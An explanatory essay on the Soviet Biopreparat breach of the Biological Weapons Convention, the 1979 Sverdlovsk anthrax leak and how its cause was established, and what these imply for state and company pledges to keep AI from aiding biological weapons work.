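# The Soviet Biopreparat Violation and Its Lessons for Pledges to Limit AI Help with Biological Weapons

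## What do the Biological Weapons Convention and an AI bioweapons pledge each forbid?

Under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), states gave up weapons that spread disease and weapons based on toxins, which are poisons produced by living things. The treaty opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975, according to the United Nations disarmament office's page on it (UNODA, *Biological Weapons Convention*). The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of such weapons, so states could still lawfully make and store them. By May 2025 the BWC had 189 member states, according to *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention* (Lele, 2025).

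The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty, signed it and secretly broke it. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, dates the violation to 1975, the year the treaty took effect. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health did part of the weapons work, and Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation the state had created in 1973–74, did much of it. The United States, which had renounced its biological weapons in 1969, kept to the treaty. We will call it the faithful state, meaning the party that keeps a pledge while its rival secretly breaks it.

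A similar promise is now under discussion for artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems that can answer scientific questions and plan laboratory work might help someone make a biological weapon. In an AI bioweapons pledge, a state or company promises to prevent AI systems from giving such help. If the United States and China both made this pledge, each would have to consider what it could lose if the other cheated as the Soviet Union did.

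### What the treaty requires

Each party to the Biological Weapons Convention agrees under Article I never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The same article bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes. Article II requires parties to destroy any of these they already hold or convert them to peaceful use.

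Article III forbids a party to transfer any of this to anyone, or to assist, encourage or induce any state, group of states or international organisation to acquire it. Article IV requires each party to take the measures needed to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. In practice, this means criminal law, licensing and export controls. Article V commits the parties to consult one another when problems arise. Under Article VI, a party that believes another has broken the treaty may complain to the UN Security Council, with its evidence. Every party must cooperate with any investigation the Council then starts.

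Articles III and IV come closest to an AI company's situation, but neither fits it well. Article III lists those whom a party may not assist, and the list does not include private persons. Tuzmukhamedov, in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...*, a 2021 UN legal note, reports that one authority nevertheless read the article as covering individuals and groups. In 2004, Security Council Resolution 1540 separately obliged states not to support non-state actors seeking such weapons. Article IV does cover private persons, but only where a state has jurisdiction or control. A company whose model helped a stranger in another country would not fit clearly under either article. Giordano (2025), in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, adds that states enforce Resolution 1540 unevenly and that sensitive capability now travels as data and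 online services, which the treaty's language was not written to cover.

Article I defines what it forbids by purpose because the same organisms have lawful uses. A ban on listed agents would have hindered the vaccine makers, hospitals and defensive laboratories that need them, and any list would have missed agents that nobody had yet thought of. According to *CB Disarmament Negotiations, 1920-1970* (1971), a history from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), in August 1969 Britain rewrote the exception in its draft to make clear that states could still develop vaccines against a possible attack. In 1971 Sweden asked that the ban cover toxins of any origin, natural or synthetic, Egypt (then the United Arab Republic) asked for the words "never in any circumstances", and the final Article I includes both.

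This breadth helps the treaty apply to newer technology. Bijl, Cürük and Ding argue in *The INTENT Framework* that Article I covers pathogens designed with AI like any others, because its test is an agent's purpose, regardless of how the agent was developed. They also acknowledge drawbacks. Intent is very hard to prove, and states can disagree about what counts as a biological weapon. For example, when Cuba accused the United States in 1996 of spreading a crop pest from an aircraft, Denmark and the Netherlands answered that the treaty did not cover insects.

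American policy shows how hard it can be to separate defensive from offensive research. A 1969 White House memorandum, quoted by Wright in *Preventing a Biological Arms Race*, confined the country's biological programme to defence but allowed research into the offensive aspects of agents where defence required it. Wright interprets this to mean that research was permissible or not because of its motive, not its product. Two laboratories could therefore do the same experiment, one lawfully and the other not. SIPRI thought the exception for peaceful purposes was necessary but expected it to lead to marginal infringements and accusations of infringement. It hoped that less secrecy around biological research would reduce the risk, but in the Soviet Union such research was almost completely secret.

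### What the negotiators took out

Britain presented the first draft of a separate treaty on biological weapons on 10 July 1969. The Soviet Union opposed it for almost two years. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the Soviets argued that the Geneva Protocol had dealt with chemical and biological weapons together, and that a treaty on biological weapons alone might intensify the chemical arms race. On 30 March 1971 the Soviet Union reversed its position and proposed its own draft of a biological weapons treaty. By 5 August it had agreed on a text with the United States, and the two countries submitted it as separate but identical drafts.

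Leitenberg writes that the American-Soviet language deleted two key provisions of the British draft, on-site verification and a ban on research. (Verification means agreed methods, such as inspections, for checking that other parties are keeping a treaty.) He is clearly right about research. The British draft would have barred each party from conducting, assisting or permitting research aimed at producing the banned agents. The Soviet draft of March 1971 had no such clause, and Britain said it regretted the omission. The August text, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume E-2, Documents on Arms Control, 1969-1972*, doesn't have one either.

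Britain had offered less verification than Leitenberg's phrase suggests. Its draft contained no routine inspections. According to SIPRI, Britain believed that verification in the usual sense was not possible for biological weapons. Fred Mulley, the minister responsible, likewise told Parliament in July 1969 that no inspection beforehand could guarantee that nobody was manufacturing them illicitly (Hansard, 1969). The Soviet side also rejected inspection. Its delegates and their allies protested, with some mockery, that there would have to be "a controller in every pharmacy, drug store, garage".

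Britain proposed a complaints procedure with two routes. A state that believed it had come under biological attack could go to the UN Secretary-General, who would investigate and report to the Security Council. A state that only suspected another state of making biological weapons had to complain to the Council and request an investigation. The August 1971 text kept only the route through the Council.

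The Soviet Union broke the treaty by secretly producing weapons. There was no attack on another state to report, so even under the British draft an accuser would have had to start at the Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto. Some delegations raised this problem at the time, and Poland replied that nobody had yet devised a better system. So the lost investigation clause would probably have changed little. The research ban might have helped somewhat more. Nobody could have enforced it without inspectors, but it would have removed the excuse that a suspect laboratory was only doing research.

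Britain's ministers cared most about another gap, the lack of an express ban on using biological weapons. The British draft had included one, but the final text did not, although its preamble reaffirms the Geneva Protocol. Joseph Godber, answering for the Foreign Office in November 1971, named the ban on use and the Secretary-General's role as the main differences between the British and Soviet drafts, and called the outcome "the best available compromise in the circumstances" (Hansard, 1971). According to a history from the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, the explicit ban on use did not return until 1996, and then in the final declaration of a review conference, not in the treaty.

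Other arms treaties of the period had some means of checking compliance. Tuzmukhamedov points to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which relies on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and to the American-Soviet agreements on strategic missiles, which each side could monitor by satellite and radar. The BWC has no equivalent. Its parties did not have to announce that they had destroyed their stocks, so no government had to admit ever having had any. Wright concludes that the treaty depended largely on the good faith, self-interest and commitment of its members.

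Later attempts to make up for the convention's lack of verification have made little progress. In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange information on laboratories and defensive programmes, but this was a political commitment without legal force. Negotiators then spent years on a binding verification protocol, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The American ambassador, Donald Mahley, said that the traditional approach to arms control was "not a workable structure for biological weapons" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). Mulley had said much the same thirty-two years earlier. A working group has been looking at the question again since 2022, but Bijl and colleagues report no consensus so far.

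### Three forms of AI bioweapons pledge

An AI pledge can mean any of at least three different promises, and signatories can easily mistake the one they signed for another.

The most familiar pledge is a promise to put safeguards on models offered to the public. When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, screen questions and answers with a second system, and close the accounts of people who keep trying. These safeguards are meant to limit uplift, the increase in a person's or group's chance of completing a harmful task because they have AI help. A company can make this promise on its own. A state can also make it by requiring the safeguards in law, which would do for AI roughly what Article IV requires states to do for laboratories. The safeguards last only as long as the company maintains them, and they protect only against people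 who have to use the model through the company.

Open-weight models need a different promise. The developer of such a model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can run it and remove its safeguards. Nobody can recall the copies afterwards. A pledge on open-weight models therefore has to apply before publication. It would require the developer to test the model and, if the results are bad, withhold it or leave certain material out of its training. It would also have to cover specialised biological models, which learn from biological data rather than general text and which scientists use for work such as designing proteins. Their makers include universities and small research groups, so a pledge signed only by the largest AI companies would miss many of them. These models also have more peaceful uses, which raises the same difficulty as Article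 I, because a tool that helps to design medicines has a hostile purpose only if somebody uses it for one.

Lastly, a state can promise not to use AI in its own biological weapons work. This adds little on paper for members of the BWC, because Article I already forbids them to develop or produce the weapons by any method, including with AI. But a new pledge could cover early research, which the BWC does not expressly limit. Much of what AI might contribute would happen at that stage, on a computer, before any agent existed in a laboratory. Negotiators would then face the argument about defence again, since a government that models a threat to prepare a vaccine will want an exemption, and a government that wants weapons will claim the same one.

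The first two promises mainly concern private individuals, whom the US and Chinese governments both have reason to fear. Only the third resembles the promise the Soviet Union made in the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke.

### Harm from the breach and loss from complying

Two neighbours promise each other not to burn their garden waste, but one of them burns it anyway, at night. Over a summer, the smoke costs the other 200 dollars in cleaning and spoiled washing, and she spends another 30 dollars taking her own waste to the dump. The harm from the breach is the 200 dollars, which she would have lost even if she had broken her own promise too. The loss from complying is the 30 dollars she would have saved by burning her waste.

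It is tempting to look at the 200 dollars and call the promise a mistake. But suppose that without any promise both of them would burn. Then a neighbour who is going to cheat will produce his smoke whether or not she signs, and signing costs her only the 30 dollars. If he turns out to be honest, she avoids the smoke, pays for the dump and ends up 170 dollars better off. Write *p* for the chance that he cheats. Signing is worth it on average when

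(1 − *p*) × 170 > *p* × 30,

which is true as long as *p* is below 85 per cent. She can distrust him a good deal and still do well to sign. If the dump charged 100 dollars, she would stand to gain 100 and to lose 100, and would need him to be more likely honest than not. The smoke is a reason to want the promise. The loss from complying is what counts against making it.

The calculation is less simple for real states, because complying can weaken them in two further ways. A state that keeps its pledge may neglect its defences, although the BWC allows protective work and so does not require this. It may also give up a threat of retaliation that would have deterred its rival. If keeping the pledge causes either of these, the resulting damage is part of the loss from complying, even if it first appears as a more harmful attack.

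The American delegation reasoned in nearly these terms when it told the Geneva negotiators why the United States had given up biological weapons. As SIPRI reports the statement, the weapons had no value as a deterrent, because answering a biological attack in kind would not be rational. They could hardly redress a military imbalance either, since their effects would take days to appear. The delegation concluded that knowing one state had kept such weapons should not change another's decision to give them up, and that inspection was unnecessary. It was claiming that a state would lose almost nothing by complying. But it believed that sole possession of nerve agents could give one side an unacceptable advantage, so it insisted on reliable verification, with inspections, before it would accept a ban on chemical weapons.

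## What did the Soviet Union build after signing, and why?

The Soviet Union decided to expand its biological weapons work before it signed the treaty banning such weapons, though most of the building came afterwards. Leitenberg dates the decision to the very end of 1971, when the Central Committee of the Communist Party, under Leonid Brezhnev, approved a massive expansion. Soviet negotiators had agreed on the treaty's text with the Americans less than five months earlier, so the leaders can hardly have meant to comply with the treaty.

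### The decision of 1971

The Soviet army had started a biological weapons programme in 1928, but by the late 1960s it was making little progress. Igor Domaradskij, who later worked in Biopreparat, recalled that the military command had considered closing it. Zilinskas (2016) gives two explanations in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. Most senior officers had come to believe that nuclear weapons were far superior to biological ones. Soviet biology was also weak, because Stalin and then Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and had banned its teaching. Lysenko lost his protection in 1964, but some of his followers kept senior posts. When Western laboratories developed genetic engineering in the early 1970s, most Soviet microbiologists did not understand the science behind it.

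Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted the money to catch up. He was a chemist in his thirties when he became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1970, and soon afterwards he became one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat institute director who later defected, said that in 1970 or early 1971 Ovchinnikov sent the Central Committee a memorandum on the need to apply the new biotechnology to weapons. Ovchinnikov reportedly modelled it on a physicist's 1938 appeal to Stalin for a nuclear weapons programme. Pasechnik never read the memorandum and had heard about it from friends at the Academy.

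Ovchinnikov supposedly said that the Central Committee would give nothing for ten new medicines: "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas acknowledges that the remark may be apocryphal, but it fits what former weapons scientists told him and Leitenberg during research for their 2012 history of the programme. Nearly all of them named Ovchinnikov as the man who won over the leadership. Several said he cared little about weapons and wanted political influence and funding for the scientists he favoured. Carus (2014), reviewing that history, also describes enterprising biologists who used the military's interest to revive a ruined field.

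Ovchinnikov also needed the generals' support, because under Brezhnev the Politburo left most military questions to the Ministry of Defence. Andrian Danilevich, a senior General Staff officer, later said that Brezhnev disliked the subject so much that he trembled when an exercise required him to decide about nuclear weapons. Ovchinnikov's natural ally was General Yefim Smirnov, an army doctor who had run the biological programme since the 1950s and had to defend it to colleagues who thought it useless. Zilinskas believes that Smirnov probably persuaded them by warning that the Americans were already using genetics to develop weapons. The General Staff then replaced Smirnov's directorate with a new one, the 15th, to run the enlarged programme.

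The formal orders followed over about three years. A top-secret edict of 1971 gave high priority to biotechnology for military use. According to Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, the government set up a secret council under the Academy of Sciences in 1972 to supervise all the weapons work, and a 1973 decree founded Biopreparat to carry out the council's decisions. Zilinskas thinks the 1971 edict had already ordered Biopreparat's creation. According to The Spectator (1993), General V. I. Ogarkov set up the network of institutes. A further edict in 1974 promoted biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry, so the scientists also got their civilian funding.

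Russia still keeps secret the papers in which Soviet leaders gave their reasons, so historians rely mainly on accounts from people who worked in Biopreparat. Zilinskas points out that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know how the leadership reached its decisions.

### Biopreparat and the ministries

Leitenberg and Smithson both count 40 to 50 facilities in the Soviet programme, and Smithson puts its staff at about 65,000 scientists, engineers and technicians. She divides them roughly like this:

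| Part of the programme | Facilities or institutes | Staff on weapons work |
|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | just under 40 | about 30,000 |
| Ministry of Defence | a dozen or so | about 15,000 |
| Ministry of Agriculture | 6 | about 10,000 |
| Ministry of Health | about a dozen | no figure |
| Academy of Sciences | 5 | no figure |

These numbers are less certain than they look. The table accounts for 55,000 of the 65,000 staff, leaving 10,000 for the health ministry, the Academy and everyone else. Its facilities add up to about 75, well above the total of 40 to 50, presumably because some did too little weapons work to count. Smithson relies for much of the breakdown on *Biohazard*, Ken Alibek's memoir of his seventeen years in Biopreparat, where he became deputy director. It is safe to say that the program employed tens of thousands of people, but the figure of 65,000 is an estimate.

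The 15th Directorate funded and supervised Biopreparat and supplied most of its staff, but to outsiders Biopreparat looked like a branch of the drug industry. It reported to the ministry for the medical and microbiological industries, and many of its plants made veterinary and pharmaceutical products for sale at home and abroad. Zilinskas thinks the disguise was credible because the Soviet Union already had a large civilian industry producing medicines and food supplements from microbes. The disguise also suited the treaty, which permits or bans work according to its purpose. To tell whether a vaccine plant was violating it, a visitor would have had to find out what the plant's owners intended.

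Other parts of the state helped. The Ministry of Trade secretly bought equipment, the KGB guarded the sites and spied on the people in them, and the Ministry of Justice had special courts and lawyers for any legal matter.

The Soviet Union kept at least seven or eight plants ready to make weapons if its leaders expected a major war. Leitenberg writes that together they could have started producing thousands of tons of agent within a year of the order. Smithson puts the capacity of one plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, at 300 tonnes of anthrax in ten months. The Soviet Union therefore did not need to hold its whole wartime supply in peacetime. It also gained a legal advantage, perhaps by accident. Article I does not mention idle factories, so an inspector who suspected a plant would have struggled to prove that it broke the treaty while it was making something harmless.

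The organisation kept its purpose from most of its employees. It recruited top graduates from the best universities, and most of them thought they were taking ordinary research jobs on bacteria or viruses. They noticed odd things, such as an instruction not to talk to scientists in neighbouring laboratories. Smithson describes four levels of access, and scientists signed a promise of secrecy at each. At the second, managers told scientists that the research would serve only to defend the country against an aggressive American weapons programme. One scientist vomited within minutes of reaching this level. At the third, managers admitted that the research was offensive, and at the fourth they explained particular weapons and some of the links between them.

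Those who stayed had good pay, special shops and holidays, and many lived in closed cities that did not appear on maps. Many objected to the work but believed they could not safely leave. The story of an American programme was useful to their managers whether or not they believed it, because it gave scientists a patriotic reason to continue. The story is therefore poor evidence of what the leaders themselves believed.

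### How far the genetic work had got by 1990

Biopreparat's main task was a secret programme called Ferment. According to CISSM, the University of Maryland research centre to which Leitenberg belongs, Ferment aimed to use genetic engineering to develop disease agents that had never existed in nature. Broadly, the scientists wanted agents that the other side's vaccines and drugs would not stop and its diagnostic tests would not detect. A parallel programme targeted crops and livestock.

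None of these aims was new. The American programme before 1969 and the Soviet one before 1972 had both pursued them by older methods, and Leitenberg writes that nearly every direction of the later Soviet research could already be seen in the American work. Genetic engineering promised to go further, but living things are hard to make into weapons. Carus points out that they often gain or lose properties unexpectedly, and a weapon designer needs predictability above all.

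Leitenberg writes that by 1990, almost two decades after signing the convention, the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents together with systems to deliver them. But its stockpiles, he writes, still consisted of classical strains that had not been genetically modified.

Smithson, drawing on Alibek and other former Biopreparat scientists, reports that Soviet scientists turned drug-resistant strains of plague and anthrax into weapons, and may have done the same with one other altered strain. They also created hybrids with material from different organisms, but funding collapsed in 1991 before these went into production. So she and Leitenberg agree that the most exotic agents never became usable weapons. They disagree about the drug-resistant strains. Part of that disagreement may be over what counts as a weapon, since a laboratory can finish one and a ministry can approve it without anyone stockpiling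 it. Some disagreement remains, however, because Smithson also reports that the Soviet Union made tonnes of one drug-resistant agent every year.

Much of the larger estimate depends on Alibek. He knew Biopreparat very well, and Smithson counts him among the few people with access to information about the entire programme. But the CIA and the US Department of Defense concluded that he exaggerated how much agent the country made, or could have made, in a year. Smithson answers that American visits to plants such as Stepnogorsk after the Soviet collapse revealed astonishing capacity. The visits support Alibek's claims about capacity but don't establish how much agent the plants actually produced.

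Alibek is less reliable on missiles. Smithson, following Alibek and others, writes that in 1988 the Soviet Union assigned its most contagious agents to the SS-18, a long-range missile. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas reject this in their book, saying that nobody ever completed or tested such a system. Alibek is most believable on Biopreparat's own institutes and plants, some of which Western visitors later saw. His claims about stockpiles and missiles, which belonged to the Ministry of Defence, need support from another source.

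The lower estimate is also uncertain. Carus notes that the 2012 history describes only two weapons, a small bomb and an aircraft sprayer, and finds it hard to believe that so massive a programme achieved so little. The history identifies some projects only by code name and has no information on the agriculture ministry's weapons work. Russia still keeps the military laboratories closed to outsiders. Leitenberg's statement that the stockpiles held only classical strains is the best supported one available, but it could be wrong.

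Soviet officials seem to have regarded the old stocks as expendable. Documents that Leitenberg cites show that in November 1986 leaders were discussing whether to destroy the stockpiles and keep the rest of the programme. Smithson, again relying partly on Alibek, reports that in the winter of 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev approved a billion-dollar, five-year plan for new agents and new production plants. The two reports are consistent, because a government with factories on standby could give up its existing stocks and still intend to have weapons in a war.

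### Why break the treaty?

After more than a decade of work on their history of the programme, Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that they could not definitively settle its motivation and purpose. Good evidence supports several explanations, which account for different parts of what happened.

The scientists' interests explain the timing. The military had been losing faith in biological weapons, but its interest revived once Ovchinnikov tied them to a new science that the country badly wanted. His lobbying also explains why so much of the money went to molecular biology. But the generals did not have to listen to him, and the scientists' wish for better laboratories does not explain why the state kept stockpiles and standby factories.

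The programme's relatively low cost made it easier to approve. Yuri Kalinin, who directed Biopreparat, described biological weapons as a surprise advantage at a small fraction of the cost of other arms. He had reason to promote his own organisation, and with tens of thousands of staff it was not cheap in itself. But it probably was cheap compared with the nuclear and missile programmes. Low cost doesn't explain why anyone wanted the programme, but it helps to explain why nobody in Moscow fought hard against it.

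Surprise is a better explanation. Zilinskas argues that the General Staff, which believed that the United States was ahead in the early 1970s, hoped to gain from weapons that no enemy knew about and could therefore not defend against. (How it might have used them is disputed.) He also lists the high probability of keeping the programme secret among the factors behind the decision. A weapon cannot deter an enemy that has never heard of it, so a state that keeps one secret presumably expects to gain more from surprise than from deterrence. The treaty made surprise easier to achieve, because a rival that trusted it had less reason to prepare.

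The remaining explanation is that Soviet leaders believed America was cheating too. This belief had a real basis at first, because the United States did have a chemical and biological programme in 1967. Raymond Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst, found an index entry in the Central Committee's files for a secret decree of August that year, which reviewed evidence that the American programme was successful and called for Soviet preparations to match it. President Nixon ended the biological part of the programme two years later, but the Soviet side was not convinced that he had. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured American weapons laboratories that were being converted to cancer research, and complained that the visit had been superficial.

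Soviet officials said that no American programme was visible because the Americans had moved it into universities and private companies. In 1977 two retired Soviet generals wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that American work on "genetic weapons" had long been under way. They may have been misled by the freedom of the American press. In 1970 an American army journal had run an article speculating about future biological weapons, and Zilinskas notes that in the Soviet Union such an article would almost always have signalled official approval. *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) suggests more simply that Soviet officials assumed the Americans would do what they themselves would have done.

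Officials in Moscow can't all have believed equally in the supposed American programme. All the former scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended KGB briefings on it, and some had found them crude. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of the KGB and of military intelligence saw the raw reports and must have known that the Americans had stopped. Military intelligence also often exaggerated American strength to win money for weapons. Leitenberg adds that between 1971 and 1992 Soviet intelligence never found a site where the Americans could have been doing such work. Sincere suspicion could explain the decision of 1971, but it is a much less convincing explanation for the next twenty years, at least among the people who read the intelligence.

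The most plausible main motive was to achieve surprise. Ovchinnikov provided the occasion, the low cost and lack of inspectors removed obstacles, and the suspected American programme gave everyone involved a justification. Zilinskas would add habit, since the programme was over forty years old and its staff wanted it to continue. The papers of the people involved remain secret and could overturn this judgement. The order of importance matters for any similar promise because greater openness can reassure a rival that cheats out of suspicion, but a rival that cheats to achieve surprise wants its partner to be honest.

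### The false American programme

The US Army and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had themselves given Soviet intelligence reasons for suspicion by feeding false information to Soviet spies for years. Ramsay's *Cold War Stories* retells the best-known case, that of an army sergeant named Cassidy. The FBI arranged for him to meet a Soviet naval attaché in 1959, and he served as a double agent for the next two decades. His task was to convince the Soviets that the United States had a large chemical weapons programme and to draw their chemists into fruitless research.

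Leitenberg writes that from 1965 the campaign covered biological as well as chemical research. One story concerned a test that the Soviets had observed near Johnston Island in the Pacific. According to *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a double agent was to lie to them about which substance the Americans had tested and say that the American programme was still vigorous.

After Nixon's decision of November 1969, the Army and the FBI kept sending messages that the United States was secretly continuing an offensive programme, although this was now false. Leitenberg calls the initiative "incomprehensibly foolish". Nobody outside the two agencies supervised the operation or knew about it at first. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of it in early 1971, and the messages had stopped by the middle of that year.

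He nevertheless concludes that it did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. He bases this on interviews with former Politburo staff, foreign ministry officials and senior scientists from the programme. He also had Central Committee documents from 1986 to 1992, in which the American messages never appear. That omission proves little, because the earliest document dates from fifteen years after the decision. The interviews are stronger evidence, though few of the people who made the decision in 1971 can have been available to answer questions.

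Others suspect that the deception did harm. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever". Ramsay reprints a newsletter's account of a conference at which Garthoff said the double-agent operation may have spurred the Soviets to produce more lethal agents. This account is third-hand, and Garthoff was referring to Cassidy's operation, which mainly concerned nerve gas. The 2012 history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas gives better support. They call the deception a "horrendous mistake" and think it may have reinforced an existing belief that the Americans had never stopped. In a passage quoted in the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), they write that the Soviets' false belief about American anthrax weapons may have led to a massive expansion of their own anthrax work.

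Leitenberg's two positions are compatible, because false reports could have persuaded Soviet planners to make more of one weapon without persuading the leadership to break the treaty. The dates allow for a larger effect, since the messages were still going out while Ovchinnikov was lobbying and stopped only months before the Central Committee gave its approval. But Soviet leaders had believed in a strong American programme since at least 1967, when they were right, and their own military intelligence was already exaggerating American strength independently of the FBI. The deception most likely helped people who already wanted the programme to argue for it. It also made the American renunciation less believable in Moscow while the two governments were negotiating the treaty.

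## What happened at Sverdlovsk in 1979, and how was the cause established?

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. At least 66 people died. The laboratory was in Compound 19. The Ministry of Defence, not Biopreparat, ran the site. The Soviet government blamed infected meat, and scientists abroad disagreed for more than a decade about whether to believe it.

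Anthrax is mainly a disease of grazing animals. The bacterium that causes it forms tough spores, and the illness a person gets depends on how the spores enter the body. People who catch anthrax from handling infected animals usually get a skin infection, and people who eat infected meat can get the intestinal form. Breathing in spores causes inhalation anthrax, which is rare in nature and usually fatal without prompt treatment. The argument over Sverdlovsk was therefore largely about whether the victims had swallowed the bacteria or inhaled them.

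### The leak and the cover story

In the usual account of the accident, someone at Compound 19 removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it, and the machines then ran for several hours. This version appears in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, a survey of such accidents. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) gives a similar version, citing Alibek's memoir and the 2012 history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas. The account is plausible, but no official inquiry has publicly confirmed it.

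In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) give the fullest description of what followed. The first victim they could trace fell ill on 4 April. For a week ambulances took patients to their local hospitals, because nobody had identified the disease. Bacteriologists confirmed anthrax on 11 April, and from the next day doctors sent suspected cases to City Hospital No. 40, which set aside areas for screening, intensive care and autopsies. Patients who died had usually spent only a day or two in hospital. The authorities buried them in one part of a city cemetery, in coffins packed with chlorinated lime.

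In the southern district where most of the patients lived, fire brigades washed buildings and trees, police shot stray dogs, and workers asphalted several dirt streets. Medical teams visited patients' homes, disinfected kitchens and gave antibiotics to their families. From mid-April local clinics offered a vaccine to 59,000 adults, and about 80 per cent took at least one dose. Newspapers and posters warned people not to eat uninspected meat, and officials at highway checkpoints confiscated and burned uninspected meat arriving from the south.

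Washing trees would be an unusual way to respond to contaminated meat, but most of the other measures fit either explanation. It is unclear how many of the people who carried them out knew the truth. Local medical officials later told Meselson's team that the KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health records, so someone in authority clearly wanted to hide it.

Soviet medical, veterinary and legal journals published the official story in 1980. They reported an outbreak of anthrax among livestock south of the city in the spring of 1979, and said that people had fallen ill after eating contaminated meat or touching diseased animals. The livestock outbreak was real, which made the story much harder to disprove.

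### The American accusation and the Soviet reply

By then the news had reached the West. *Posev*, a Russian émigré magazine published in Frankfurt, reported it early in 1980, and the *New York Times* ran the story on its front page on 19 March, as the United States made its suspicions public. The American government repeatedly asked the Soviet government for an explanation and received the same one each time.

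The US government published its own account in the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986), a booklet for Congress and the public. It said that an explosion in a pressurised system had probably caused the release, and estimated that as much as 10 kilograms of spores had escaped. It cited reports that hundreds of people had died within seven to ten days and that there may have been 1,000 or more cases in the following weeks. It also said that the military had taken total control within two weeks and that aircraft had sprayed rooftops with decontaminant.

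The agency was right that anthrax had leaked from a military site and that people had inhaled it, but it was less reliable on the details. Meselson's team later found that soldiers had taken little or no part in the public health work, and the team's evidence does not support a death toll in the hundreds. The booklet also presented most of its account as the agency's analysis without saying how the agency knew, so outside scientists could not check it.

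The Soviet claim that bad meat caused the outbreak could be questioned without secret sources. About 700 people in the Soviet Union caught anthrax in 1978, and about 95 per cent of cases there were normally skin infections. That implied about 17 intestinal cases a year nationwide. When Soviet doctors presented their figures in the United States in 1988, they reported 96 cases in and around Sverdlovsk, 79 of them intestinal and 17 on the skin. The area had supposedly seen more than four times the country's usual annual number of intestinal cases in about six weeks. A single large batch of bad meat might have done this, but the figures should have made people suspicious.

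Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard, had been asking since 1983 to investigate at first hand. In 1986 Soviet officials invited him to Moscow to meet four physicians who had gone to Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. Two of them came to the United States in 1988 and gave the presentations. Four of the Americans who took part, including Meselson, thought the visitors had made "a plausible case" but that it needed more evidence from autopsies and the pattern of infection. They described this reaction in 1994, when they already knew the answer, and they may have been more convinced in 1988 than they remembered.

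Two years later, Meselson was still not accusing the Soviet Union. On 1 May 1990 he told a congressional subcommittee that, to the best of his knowledge, "no nation possesses a stockpile of biological or toxin weapons" (House Judiciary Committee, *Biological Weapons Act of 1989*, 1990). According to Leitenberg, the Soviet Union did have such stockpiles. Britain and the United States protested privately to Moscow that year, based on what the defector Pasechnik had told them, but the public knew nothing about it.

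### Yeltsin's admission

The official story began to lose credibility inside the Soviet Union in 1990, when the press interviewed Sverdlovsk doctors who doubted it. Officials at Compound 19 replied that in 1979 they had been developing a better anthrax vaccine and knew of no leak.

Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president in 1992, had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region at the time of the outbreak. Meselson's *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (1993) reports that the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* quoted him on 27 May 1992 as saying he had asked Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, to investigate. He said the KGB had later admitted that "our military developments were the cause".

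This was an important admission, but he gave no details and published no documents. Two of his own officials then said they doubted that the infection had come from the military site: General Anatoly Kuntsevich, who chaired the presidential committee on biological and chemical disarmament, and General Valentin Yevstigneyev, who was in charge of biological defence. Kuntsevich's committee promised its own investigation but had published no results by November 1994. Anyone who still believed that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak could reasonably have asked for better proof.

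### The autopsies

Two Sverdlovsk pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had taken part in the 1979 autopsies, and notes and tissue samples from 42 victims had survived. Meselson's team reached the city in June 1992, and two of its members, the American pathologist David Walker and Olga Yampolskaya, re-examined the tissue with Abramova and Grinberg. Yampolskaya had treated victims in intensive care and was one of the four physicians Meselson had met in Moscow.

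Infection from inhaled anthrax spores first damages the lymph nodes in the chest, which drain the lungs, whereas infection from swallowed spores should first damage the nodes around the intestines. In *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak*, Abramova, Grinberg and colleagues (1993) found bleeding and dead tissue in the chest nodes of all 42 victims, but inflamed intestinal nodes in only nine. Eleven victims also had a patch of severe pneumonia where the bacteria had apparently entered the body.

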